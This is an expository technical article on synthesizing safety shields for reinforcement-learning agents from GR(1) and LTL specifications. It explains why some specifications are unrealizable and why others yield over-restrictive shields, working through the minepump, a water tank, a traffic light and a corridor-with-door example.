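# Unrealizable and over-restrictive specifications in reactive shield synthesis

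## Shields, specifications and the synthesis game

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It observes its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. Some errors can be dangerous, and an agent with a high average reward can still make them. A shield is a separate component that permits, blocks or replaces the agent's actions at run time so that certain errors never happen. A synthesis algorithm computes the shield from a specification, which is a set of logical formulas that state what the system must ensure and how the environment behaves.

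Synthesis does not always produce a useful shield. For some specifications, no shield exists because the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. For others, a shield exists but keeps the agent safe only by preventing it from doing its task. The synthesis algorithm solves a two-player game between the environment and the shielded agent, and both failures arise in this game.

The term "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small synthesized circuit to a chip design too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a farm road and a highway. The controller may depend on sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but its shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and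 green never passes from one road to the other without an all-red phase. The shield must be correct, meaning that its output obeys the rules even when the controller's does not. It must also interfere as little as possible, since the controller has useful behaviour that the rules don't cover. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) replaced the chip design with a learning agent.

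### Before the agent chooses, or after

In the learning loop, a shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield computes the set of safe actions, and the agent picks one of them. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and substitutes another action if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, offer both as wrappers for Gymnasium, a common Python interface for learning environments. Their pre-shield gives the agent a mask with one true-or-false entry per action. Their post-shield gets the substitute action from a fallback function that the user supplies, which might always brake or might pick the safe action with the highest Q-value (the agent's estimate of long-run reward).

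Masking leaves the final decision with the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Correction is easier to add and works even on an agent that has finished learning. However, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that overwriting actions during training can slow exploration, and that the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose. They recommend crediting the reward to the action the environment executed. For the rejected action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a punishment or the same reward as its substitute. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

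Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits an action if the probability of an eventual violation, given the safest possible behaviour afterwards, is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. A shield with an absolute guarantee permits an action only if no behaviour of the environment, however unlikely, can force a violation later. A state in which such a shield permits no action is a deadlock.

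To guarantee safety, a shield must plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. Outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and inflow is between 1 and 2 whenever the valve is open. The level must stay above 0 and below 100, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The synthesized shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. A level of 94 litres is within the limits, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise it to 100.

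The limit of 93 depends on the stated flow rates. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds with no outflow would then add 9 litres to a tank with room for 7. The proof that the shield is correct would still be valid, because it covers only the stated flow rates. A shield's guarantee applies only when the environment behaves as modelled, so the way a specification expresses that model matters a great deal.

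### Temporal logic and the GR(1) form

Specifications for shields usually come in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary true-or-false logic with operators about time. Time runs in discrete steps, and a trace is an infinite sequence of steps, each giving a value to every variable. The operators needed here are:

- X p ("next"): p holds in the next step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and in every later step.
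- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or in some later step.
- GF p ("infinitely often"): at every point of the trace, p holds then or at some later point.
- Y p ("yesterday"): p held in the previous step. At the first step Y p is false.

One direction of the tank's valve rule is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

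This rule is a safety requirement because a finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The tank is eventually full" is a liveness requirement. No finite stretch violates it, since the tank could still fill up later.

Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL that can hold both kinds. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give the standard account. The variables fall into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. (For a shielded agent, the system is the agent and the shield together.) The specification is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees by the system:

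```
(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ)  →  (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)
```

Each side has three parts. The initial conditions θₑ and θₛ restrict the first step. The transition relations ρₑ and ρₛ express the safety requirements by restricting how one step may follow another. The justice conditions a₁ to aₘ and g₁ to gₙ express the liveness requirements, and each must hold infinitely often. The environment moves first in every step, so ρₑ may refer only to the current step and the next inputs, while ρₛ may also refer to the next outputs.

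A lift controller from the same work has most of these parts. Initially, no button is pressed and the lift is at the first floor. Under the transition assumptions, a pressed button stays pressed until the lift reaches that floor, and then clears. The transition guarantees require, among other things, that the lift move at most one floor per step. For every floor j, the justice guarantee GF(button j → lift at floor j) ensures that the lift answers every call, because if it never came, button j would stay pressed and the implication would be false from then on. The specification needs no justice assumption.

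The formula is an implication, which is true whenever its left side is false, so on a plain reading the system may break its guarantees as long as the environment breaks an assumption at some point, even much later. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* illustrates this with two counters. The environment's counter can go up to 10 and the system's up to 5, and each side must increase its own counter at every step, so both must eventually fail. On the plain reading, the system can still satisfy the specification because the environment will eventually fail. On the strict reading, the system must keep its transition rules for as long as the environment has kept its own, so it cannot satisfy the specification because it reaches its limit first. GR(1) synthesis normally uses the strict reading, because a designer wants to know when a system can succeed only by breaking its own safety rules.

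### The game, and what realizable means

Synthesis treats the specification as the rules of a game. In each round, the environment picks input values that ρₑ allows. The system sees them and answers with output values that ρₛ allows. If the environment has no legal input, the system wins, and if the system has no legal output, the environment wins. If play goes on forever, the justice conditions decide the winner. The system wins if each of g₁ to gₙ holds infinitely often, or if at least one of a₁ to aₘ does not. When there are only safety requirements, the system wins every infinite play because it has never broken a rule.

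A strategy for the system is a rule for choosing outputs based on what the system has seen so far. The winning region W is the set of states from which some strategy wins against every behaviour of the environment. For safety requirements, the algorithm finds W by repeatedly discarding states from which the environment can force a violation. A specification is realizable if, for every initial input that the assumptions allow, the system has an initial output that puts the game in W, and unrealizable otherwise.

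A shield follows directly from W. In game state g, after observation l, the pre-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues permits the actions

```
{ a | δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }
```

where δ gives the next state. Their post-shield passes action a on if δ(g, l, a) is in W and otherwise substitutes an action for which this holds. Such an action always exists inside W, since from a winning state the system can by definition answer any legal input and still be winning. The shield therefore cannot deadlock as long as the environment behaves as the model describes.

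Realizability is stronger than satisfiability. A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace of inputs and outputs fulfils it, which may require a cooperative environment. Early researchers in synthesis from temporal logic checked only for satisfiability, as Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann recount in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (2018). In *Debugging Formal Specifications*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem define a specification as realizable if a system can produce a valid output trace for every input trace, with each output depending only on past and present inputs.

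With one input x and one output y, the guarantee G(y ↔ X x) requires the output now to equal the input in the next step. It is satisfiable, because the trace in which x and y are always true fulfils it. It is unrealizable because the system has to choose y first, and the environment can then set the next x to the opposite value. If the system knew the input sequence in advance, it could output the same sequence shifted one step earlier, but without that knowledge it would have to predict the future. Mistakes of this kind are hard to spot by reading a specification, since each formula looks reasonable and a designer can easily write down example traces that fulfil all of them.

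### The minepump

A small specification for a mine pump is a classic benchmark in this field. The version below comes from *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025). The pump has to prevent flooding, but running it near methane risks an explosion. The inputs are highwater and methane, and the only output is pump.

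```
High-water guarantee:    G(highwater → X pump)
Methane guarantee:       G(methane → X ¬pump)
Drainage assumption:     G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater)
No-overlap assumption:   G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)
```

In words, the pump must run in the step after high water and be off in the step after methane. Pumping for two consecutive steps clears the high water, and high water and methane never occur together. All four formulas restrict single steps and their neighbours, so the specification has transition parts but no justice parts.

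The specification is realizable because the no-overlap assumption prevents the two guarantees from conflicting. The drainage assumption matters only if the designer adds the liveness requirement that high water eventually clears.

One winning strategy switches the pump on after high water and off in every other case. This strategy is correct but stricter than the specification, which allows the pump to be on or off when there is neither high water nor methane. A maximally permissive shield allows every action that keeps the game in the winning region.

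| Current inputs | Fixed strategy: next pump setting | Permissive shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| High water only | on | on |
| Methane only | off | off |
| Neither | off | on or off |
| Both | not covered (assumption broken) | not covered (assumption broken) |

Each safety requirement has exactly one most permissive shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines it as the shield that allows the largest set of actions in every state. It is the union of all shields for the requirement. Combining them is safe because an action that any one of them allows in a winning state leads only to winning states, where the same reasoning applies.

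The extra freedom in the "neither" row makes room for learning. Georgescu and colleagues turn the mine into a simulation in which electricity costs 1 or 4 units depending on the tariff, switching the pump incurs a charge, and high water incurs a penalty. The water counts as high from level 10, and each step of pumping removes 6 units. An agent can do well by pumping early, while power is cheap, which the fixed strategy never does. In training, where the no-overlap assumption held, the fixed strategy scored about −850 on average, and an agent trained with deep Q-learning under a shield that enforced both guarantees scored about −807. The gain was modest, about 5%, and both complied with the guarantees in every run.

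### What synthesis costs

The time synthesis takes depends heavily on the specification's logic. Solving a game with only safety requirements takes time linear in the number of edges in its graph. For GR(1), *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* gives a bound of O(nm|Σ|²) symbolic steps, where m and n are the numbers of justice assumptions and justice guarantees, respectively, and |Σ| is the number of possible states. A symbolic step operates on a whole set of states at once, computing the states from which a player can force the game into that set in one move.

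"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which doubles with every Boolean variable. The minepump has 3 variables and so 8 states, while a specification with 30 variables has about a billion. Symbolic methods often avoid listing the states, but this growth is still the main practical limit.

Realizability is much harder to decide for full LTL, where it is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. The classical method translates the formula into an automaton, then makes that automaton deterministic so that a game can use it. Each step contributes one exponential. GR(1) avoids both steps because its parts already correspond to deterministic automata, but it is less expressive. For example, it has no general way to state several separate guarantees of the form "if p happens infinitely often, then so does q".

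Checking realizability means solving the game, so testing many variants of a specification requires solving it once for each variant. Georgescu and colleagues use Spectra, an open-source specification language and tool set for GR(1), to solve the game again whenever their method changes a specification. They report that synthesis itself is efficient, but that repeatedly proposing and checking changes can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or changes are frequent.

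## Why no shield exists for some safety specifications

A shield exists when the system can win the synthesis game from the start, so deciding whether one exists means computing the winning region W. For safety requirements, a single operation is enough. Given a set S of states, it finds the states from which the system can force the game into S in one step. In words, the definition that Bloem and colleagues give in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* is:

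```
Pre(S) = { s | for every next input that ρₑ allows in s,
               there is an output that ρₛ allows
               and that leads to a state in S }
```

The environment moves first, so the output may depend on the input. If some legal input in a state leaves the system without a legal output, that state is not in Pre(S) for any set S.

The algorithm starts with Z₀, the set of all states, and computes Z₁ = Pre(Z₀), Z₂ = Pre(Z₁) and so on. Z₁ contains the states from which the system can survive one more step, and Z₂ those from which it can survive two. Each set lies inside the previous one, so with finitely many states the sequence must stop shrinking. It stops at the greatest fixpoint, νZ. Pre(Z), which equals W.

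If the fixpoint computation removes a state in round i, the environment can leave the system without a legal output within i steps of that state. So from every state, either the system or the environment has a winning strategy. When no shield exists, the environment has a strategy, called a counterstrategy, that defeats every possible system. Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, use the same fixpoint to compute the most permissive controller, so a single run either produces that controller or proves that none exists.

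### The minepump without its assumptions

Without its two assumptions, the minepump specification has only two guarantees, that the pump is on in the step after high water and that it is off in the step after methane. High water, methane and pump are each true or false in a state, so there are eight states.

| | Both assumptions removed | No-overlap assumption restored |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 states | 8 states |
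| After round 1 | 6 states | 6 states |
| After round 2 | 0 states | 6 states |

Round 1 discards the two states that have both high water and methane, since the next pump setting would have to be on and off at once. Round 2 keeps a state only if the system can stay within the remaining six states whatever the next inputs are. The environment can always choose high water and methane together, so no state passes and the winning region is empty.

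The no-overlap assumption forbids that choice of next inputs. Round 1 still discards the same two states, but the other six now remain after round 2. The system turns the pump on after high water, turns it off after methane, and can do either if neither was present. Each of these moves leads back to one of the six states. Restoring only the drainage assumption would not help, because the environment could present high water and methane together in the first step, before the pump has run.

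### Three nested fixpoints for GR(1)

Surviving is not enough when the specification also has liveness requirements. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) gives the formula for the simplest case, with one justice assumption a and one justice guarantee g. In the notation used here it is:

```
W = νZ. μY. νX. (g ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬a ∧ Pre(X))
```

The symbol μ stands for a least fixpoint, which starts from the empty set and grows. As *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) explains, the formula lets the system move into three kinds of states:

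- Goal states, where g holds and the system can carry on winning afterwards (the Z part).
- States that bring the system closer to g (the Y part). Y grows outwards from the goal, one layer at a time, so the system cannot circle forever without arriving.
- Waiting states, where a is false (the X part). The system may stay in them forever, because the environment is then breaking its assumption.

Suppose a smaller mine has only methane and a pump. The pump must be off in the step after methane, and it must run infinitely often. With no assumption about methane, the outer fixpoint shrinks from all four states to three, then one, then none. The state with methane present and the pump off is removed first, because the environment can keep the pump off forever by supplying methane at every step. The other states are removed later because the environment can force the game from them into states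 already removed.

If the specification adds the assumption that methane is absent infinitely often, all four states are winning. While methane is present, the system waits until it clears and the pump can run. If the methane never clears, the assumption is false.

With several justice guarantees, the algorithm keeps one Z set for each and links them in a cycle, so that after reaching g₁ the system must be able to go on to g₂, and after the last one back to g₁. With several justice assumptions, it computes an X set for each and takes their union. Bloem and colleagues store the intermediate sets and build the strategy from them. The system moves to the lowest-numbered Y layer available until it reaches the current goal, then switches to the next goal. If it can do neither, it stays in a waiting set.

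Three nested loops would naively take a number of steps cubic in the number of states, but the algorithm reduces this to quadratic by not restarting the inner loops from scratch. In the version from *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), each new round of the outer loop starts X from its previous result.

The initial conditions matter only in a final check, which *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) describes as testing whether the system can enter a winning state for every initial choice by the environment.

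### Reasoning models on full LTL

For full LTL, the game can be far larger, and dedicated tools often run out of time or memory. *Natural Synthesis* (May 2026) reports how well reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, do on the same task. The test set was the 1,586 specifications of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. For each one, the model had to write a circuit in the hardware language Verilog, either a system that satisfies the specification or an environment strategy that proves it unrealizable. A model checker, which examines every possible execution of a circuit, then verified the answer or returned a counterexample for the model to learn from.

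OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications without feedback and 1,467 after two rounds of counterexamples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 1,193 to 1,355. The tool that won the competition, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 with a limit of one hour and 160 GB of memory per specification. GPT-5.5's result depended mostly on long reasoning, as it solved only 123 without reasoning tokens.

Of the 1,392 specifications that GPT-5.5 solved without feedback, 640 were realizable and 752 unrealizable, and the paper concludes that the method handles both kinds equally well. The exact success rate for each kind is unavailable because the competition gives the status of only 877 specifications. The lowest possible rates are 77% for realizable specifications, if all 194 unsolved ones were realizable, and 79% for unrealizable specifications, if all 194 were unrealizable.

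Using a model to find a strategy does not yet replace the fixpoint computation for shields. When the model finds no answer, it remains unknown whether the specification is realizable, whereas the fixpoint computation always settles this given enough time and memory. Even when the model succeeds, it finds only one strategy, and a permissive shield needs the whole winning region.

### What makes a specification unrealizable

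The fixpoint computation shows that the system loses, but not what the designer got wrong. There are several possibilities, and they need different remedies.

**Contradictory guarantees.** For an output o, the guarantees G o and G ¬o contradict each other on every trace. Most contradictions are harder to see because they depend on the inputs. Könighofer and colleagues describe a controller that decides when two philosophers may eat. The food is either always poisoned or never poisoned. The philosophers must not eat at the same time, and neither may go hungry forever. This specification is realizable, but in a simulation the controller lets a philosopher eat poisoned food, so the designer adds a guarantee that nobody ever eats if the food is always poisoned. With poisoned food, the new guarantee contradicts the requirement that neither philosopher goes hungry forever, which makes the specification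 unrealizable.

The new specification is unrealizable because, if a philosopher is always hungry and the food is always poisoned, the controller must either feed the philosopher poisoned food or let them starve. The new guarantee and the one against starvation form an unrealizable core, since they conflict even without the rule against eating at the same time, and each is realizable without the other.

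**An environment model that allows too much.** The minepump's guarantees also conflict on some inputs, but a designer may prefer to assume that those inputs never occur. Solving the game does not show whether the guarantees or the environment model is at fault. Könighofer and colleagues point out that replacing any assumption with "false" makes every specification realizable, so in that sense any assumption could be at fault. Their search therefore takes the assumptions as intended and looks for faults only on the system's side. Whether high water and methane can occur together depends on the mine, and if they can, assuming that they never do produces a shield without making the mine safer.

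Liveness requirements are especially sensitive to a loose environment model, because the environment can often violate them just by waiting. Georgescu and colleagues add a requirement that high water always clears eventually. They say this makes the specification unrealizable under the original assumptions, because permanent methane would keep the pump off forever. However, this scenario requires high water and methane at the same time, so it is possible only if the no-overlap assumption has already been dropped.

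A specification can be unrealizable because the game starts outside the winning region, even if that region contains many states. In the minepump example, suppose the designer includes the no-overlap assumption in the transition relation ρₑ, where it limits the next inputs, but omits it from the initial condition θₑ. The environment can then start with high water and methane together, so the specification is unrealizable even though six of the eight states are winning. The 100-litre water tank can have the same problem. If it starts at 99 litres with a newly opened valve, it is within its limits but may overflow before the valve is allowed to close. In such cases, only the initial conditions need to change.

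Some safety specifications have no shield because a shield has too little control. It can change the system's outputs but not its inputs, so it may have to act well before anything visibly goes wrong. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues give an example with one input and one output. If the output doesn't match the input in the first state, the next input alone determines whether the system enters an unsafe state, so the shield must correct the mismatch immediately. A shield whose corrections took effect one step late would have to guess the input in advance, so no such shield exists.

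**Too little information.** The operator Pre assumes that the system sees every input before it responds. The minepump can tolerate some loss of information. Under the no-overlap assumption, a controller without a methane sensor can still use the fixed strategy of pumping only after high water, though it can no longer pump early. But if both sensors report two steps late, the controller must set the pump before it learns which guarantee applies, and the environment can make either setting wrong.

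### Shields that may interfere for only k steps

A specification can be realizable and still not have the kind of shield the designer wants. Shields for hardware must interfere as little as possible, which Bloem and colleagues formalize in *Shield Synthesis* as the k-stabilizing shield. This shield leaves the design's output unchanged until the design makes a mistake, which is an output that would take the game out of the winning region. The shield may then deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the mistake. If the design makes another mistake during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the requirements but no longer limits its interference.

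After a correction, the shield cannot determine which correct output was intended. For example, if the farm road has green and the traffic-light controller wrongly gives green to both roads, the intended output could have been green for the farm road only, or red for both. The synthesis algorithm therefore tracks every state that a correct output could have led to, and narrows them down as more outputs arrive. It adds a counter that starts at k after a mistake, and solves a safety game in which the shield loses if it breaks a requirement or changes the design's output outside the recovery period. If the shield cannot win with k = 1, the algorithm tries k = 2, and so on.

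For the traffic light, k = 1 is enough. In one test, the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and the shield replaced that output with red for both. One step later, the highway could legally turn green, so the shield's output matched the controller's again. If the shield had kept the farm road green, it would have had to intervene again.

For the AMBA bus arbiter, which decides which component may use a shared connection on a chip, some sets of requirements have no 1-stabilizing shield. G1+2+3 has one, and synthesis took 0.1 seconds. G1+2+4 and G1+2+3+5 needed 2-stabilizing shields, and synthesis took 7.8 and 242 seconds respectively. For three other sets, synthesis ran for more than an hour without a result. Pandya and Wakankar reproduce later figures in which one of those three, G1+2+4+5, took 3,993 seconds, just over the original limit. Synthesis can be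 slow because it tracks sets of possible states, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the specification.

Some realizable specifications have no k-stabilizing shield for any finite k. Bloem and colleagues describe one with outputs o₁ and o₂ that allows only two behaviours: o₁ stays on and o₂ off forever, or o₁ stays off forever. A system can satisfy it by picking one behaviour and keeping to it. But if the design starts with both outputs on, which neither behaviour allows, the shield has to commit to one of them. The design can then follow the other, so a single mistake can force the shield to deviate forever.

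Raising k one step at a time cannot show that no k works, because each failure could mean that k is too small. The appendix to *Shield Synthesis* uses a different game, in which the shield must finish its recovery periods infinitely often. A finite k works exactly when the shield can win this game, and in that case the computation also gives a value for k.

Whether a shield exists also depends on when the limit on deviation applies. Pandya and Wakankar consider a shield that may never deviate from the design's output for more than k steps in a row. This requirement is often unrealizable, because a design that makes mistakes for longer than k steps can force the shield to keep correcting it. In the variant without a fail-safe mode, the limit applies only while the design is behaving correctly. The shield may deviate for as long as the mistakes continue, but must return to the design's output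 within k steps once they stop.

### When the permitted set is empty

A designer might deploy a shield for an unrealizable specification, or the environment might violate an assumption the shield relies on. In either case, the game can be in a state outside W from which no action leads back into W, and the shield deadlocks.

The construction by Bloem and colleagues requires the controller to follow its winning strategy only when the current state is in W and the environment's input is legal. Otherwise, any output satisfies the rule. Implementing the rule literally therefore produces a shield that permits every action in such a state, while implementing the set of safe actions produces one that permits none.

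How much is lost depends on the system. If high water and methane coincide once, the pump has to break one guarantee in the next step, but the game can return to the six winning states immediately afterwards. A tank that has passed its last safe level may be unable to avoid overflowing. The agent must still act in both cases, and designers use several fallbacks.

| Fallback | Pump setting after high water and methane together | What it gives up |
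|---|---|---|
| Pass the agent's action through | Whatever the agent chose | All protection in that state |
| Drop the high-water guarantee | Off | Protection against flooding, in every state |
| Drop the methane guarantee | On | Protection against explosions, in every state |
| Use a default action | Fixed in advance | The agent's choice, and whichever guarantee the default breaks |
| Use a relative risk threshold | Any setting close to the lowest estimated risk | A fixed upper limit on risk |

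Georgescu and colleagues tested the first three, and none met the mine's requirements after the no-overlap assumption failed. Passing the action through lets the shield enforce both guarantees as long as the assumption holds. If the designer drops a guarantee, the shield never enforces both, but the designer can decide in advance which danger is worse, and in a mine most people would rather risk a flood than an explosion.

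A default action cannot restore the safety guarantee in a deadlock, because every action there, including the default, leads out of the winning region. A good default can still delay the violation, make it less harmful or give the environment time to behave normally again. The traffic light shield never reaches a deadlock because red on both roads satisfies all three rules in every state, which makes the specification realizable.

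Probabilistic shields can avoid an empty set of permitted actions by comparing actions with each other. Let r(a) be the estimated probability of a violation after action a, and let r* be the lowest such probability in the current state. A relative threshold permits a if δ · r(a) ≤ r*, where δ is a number above 0 and at most 1. The safest action always passes. With δ = 0.8 and a safest action that carries a 40% risk, the shield permits every action with a risk of up to 50%, whereas an absolute limit of 10% would permit none. Pranger and Könighofer's shield compares actions only when none meets its absolute limit. In both designs the agent can always act, but the permitted actions may all be unsafe.

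## Shields that are safe but stop the agent from making progress

If a safety specification is realizable and the environment behaves as modelled, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, but that action may be to stand still. Safety requirements only state what must never happen, so an agent that does nothing usually satisfies them. For example, the three traffic-light rules hold if the lights on both roads stay red forever. Könighofer and colleagues point out that without the guarantees against starvation, their controller for the two philosophers could keep both from ever eating.

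Standing still can be unsafe. In the car platoon that Brorholt and colleagues study, the gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres, so a car that stopped for good would break the upper limit once the car ahead drove far enough. Designers can sometimes build progress into a safety requirement this way, but most "never" rules do not require progress.

A shield is over-restrictive if it satisfies its specification but blocks behaviour that the task needs and the designer regards as safe. Even the most permissive shield for a given specification and environment model can be over-restrictive, because the specification or the model may be too strict. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield with an absolute guarantee may block most actions. Researchers long treated progress as a secondary concern. *Synthesis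 of Admissible Shields* (2019) acknowledges that its shields enforce only safety and lists liveness as future work.

### Deadlock, confinement and endless movement

*Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) distinguishes deadlock from livelock, in which a robot can keep moving forever but cannot reach one of its goals without breaking a safety requirement. In the paper's example, a robot has to get from the left end of a hallway to the right end, and must not be in a certain room while it senses a person. If it senses a person at every step, it can move through the first four rooms forever but cannot safely reach the right end.

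For shields, it is useful to divide livelock further, because the remedies differ:

- **Deadlock:** the shield permits no action.
- **Confinement:** the shield always permits some action, but no sequence of permitted actions leads to the goal, even if the environment cooperates.
- **Endless movement:** some sequences of permitted actions lead to the goal, but the environment can always stop the agent from completing one.

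The hallway robot is in endless movement, since it could pass through the room if the person left.

### A corridor with a door

In this example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and has to reach cell 5. A door covers cells 3 and 4, and it must never be closed while the robot is in either of them. In each step, the door first takes a position, open or closed. The robot sees this position and then stays where it is or moves one cell. The door starts closed, and the specification includes no assumptions about when it opens or closes after that.

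Suppose the robot cannot reverse. There are ten states, one for each combination of cell and door position, and two of them break the rule immediately. The fixpoint computation also removes cell 3 with the door open. If the door closes next, the robot can only stay in cell 3 or advance to cell 4, and the closed door covers both. Cell 4 with the door open is winning, because the robot can always leave for cell 5. Seven winning states remain, including the goal, but the robot can only reach the goal through cell 3. The shield therefore blocks every move into cell 3 and confines the robot to cells 1 and 2, even if the real door never closes.

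If the robot can reverse, cell 3 is winning while the door is open, because the robot can return to cell 2 when the door closes. The shield now allows the robot to enter. However, the robot needs the door open for two consecutive steps to cross, one to enter cell 3 and one to move on to cell 4. It may never cross, because the door can repeatedly open for one step and close as soon as the robot is in cell 3.

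Assumptions about the door can restore progress, but the two robots need different ones.

| Assumption about the door | Robot that cannot reverse | Robot that can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| It is open infinitely often | Stays in cells 1 and 2 | Door can turn it back forever |
| It is open for two consecutive steps infinitely often | Stays in cells 1 and 2 | Reaches cell 5 |
| Every opening lasts at least three steps | May enter, but the door may never open | May enter, but the door may never open |
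| Every opening lasts at least three steps, and the door is open infinitely often | Reaches cell 5 | Reaches cell 5 |

The robot that cannot reverse needs a safety assumption about how long each opening lasts, plus a liveness assumption that the door opens at all. An assumption only about how often the door opens is not enough, because the door could close on the robot and still open infinitely often afterwards. A failed attempt only delays the robot that can reverse, so the liveness assumption in the second row is enough for it.

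For the robot that cannot reverse, it would not be enough for each opening to last at least two steps. The door could open in the first step, while the robot moves from cell 1 to cell 2. If the robot entered cell 3 in the second step, the door could close on it in the third. If the robot instead waited for a new opening, the door could stay open forever, so no new opening would come.

*Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) makes the same distinction in its automatic repairs, which remove deadlocks by restricting single transitions and livelocks by adding liveness assumptions.

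### How the environment model causes each failure

If the real door can close at any moment, the corridor shield correctly stops the robot that cannot reverse from entering cell 3. The shield is over-restrictive only if the model includes door behavior that never occurs in reality or that the designer considers too unlikely to matter.

**Pessimistic models.** Suppose an open door has a 0.1% chance of closing at each step. A shield that must guarantee safety absolutely still blocks cell 3. But a robot that cannot reverse is at risk for only one step of the crossing, so its total risk is 0.1%, and a shield that allows up to 1% risk would let it through.

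However, Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that tolerates some risk cannot both keep the probability of harm within a limit and allow every policy that respects this limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with an action that is certain to cause harm. Two policies take the harmful action in only one room, and both are within the limit. A shield that allows both policies has to allow the harmful action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always causes harm.

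Pessimism also overstates the risk of endless movement. If the door is open at random in half of all steps, the robot that can reverse gets from cell 2 to cell 5 in seven steps on average, and the probability that the door turns it back forever is zero. The robot still loses the game, because probabilities are not part of the game.

Designers use coarse models because synthesis for detailed ones can take too long. Brorholt and colleagues stopped the synthesis of a joint shield for a platoon of three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. They synthesized a shield for a single car in 6.5 seconds. That car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

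The simpler model initially left most cars without any shield. A car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after a collision it stops and is no longer guaranteed to avoid the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues solved this by synthesizing each car's shield under the assumption that the car behind never crashes into it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

In the corridor, a coarse model can make the shield confine a robot that could otherwise keep moving forever. Suppose the position sensor reports cells 2, 3 and 4 as a single zone called "doorway". When the door closes, the robot that can reverse may step back and still be in the doorway, so the shield never lets it leave cell 1. Assuming the door stays open longer doesn't help, because in this model a forward move can also end in the doorway, any number of times in a row. The designer needs a more precise model.

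An optimistic model can cause a deadlock when the real environment behaves differently. If the designer assumes that the door always stays open for three steps but it closes after one, the robot that cannot reverse is stuck in cell 3 with no permitted action.

Pessimistic risk estimates can have the same effect because, as *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) points out, a fixed risk limit can leave a shield with no permitted action. The estimates depend partly on how the agent is assumed to behave later. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that using the highest possible risk, instead of the risk under the safest later behaviour, would give stricter guarantees. In the corridor, this would mean assuming that the robot later enters cell 3 and stays there, so almost every action would look dangerous, even waiting in cell 1.

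### Testing whether a specification is too strict

A designer can test for over-restriction before training an agent by adding the desired progress to the specification as a guarantee and checking realizability again. Könighofer and colleagues introduced this reduction for specifications that forbid behaviour the designer wants. If the extended specification is realizable, the original allows the desired behaviour. If it is unrealizable, no system can satisfy both the original and the added guarantee, so the designer can use the methods for debugging unrealizable specifications to find the conflict.

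When the extended specification is realizable, the most permissive shield for the original specification lets the agent make progress. Any strategy that satisfies the extended specification also satisfies the original, so the shield permits every action that strategy takes. A shield that follows one fixed strategy may block actions the agent needs to make progress. With either shield, the agent can still waste time, because a shield for the original specification does not enforce progress, unlike a shield built for liveness.

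Könighofer and colleagues let the designer describe the desired behaviour by editing a simulated trace. The designer sets each signal in each step to 0, 1 or "don't care". The tool turns the edited trace into a guarantee that the outputs match the trace whenever the inputs do. If the inputs in the trace violate an assumption, the tool issues a warning, because the system then doesn't have to meet any guarantees.

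For the corridor, two versions of the test distinguish confinement from endless movement:

| Added guarantee | Robot that cannot reverse | Robot that can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 5 if the door stays open from the first step on | Unrealizable | Realizable |
| Reach cell 5 whatever the door does | Unrealizable | Unrealizable |

The robot that cannot reverse fails even the easier version, because it would have to enter cell 3 before knowing that the door will stay open. The robot that can reverse passes, because it can move forward while the door is open and retreat if the door closes, at which point the added guarantee no longer applies.

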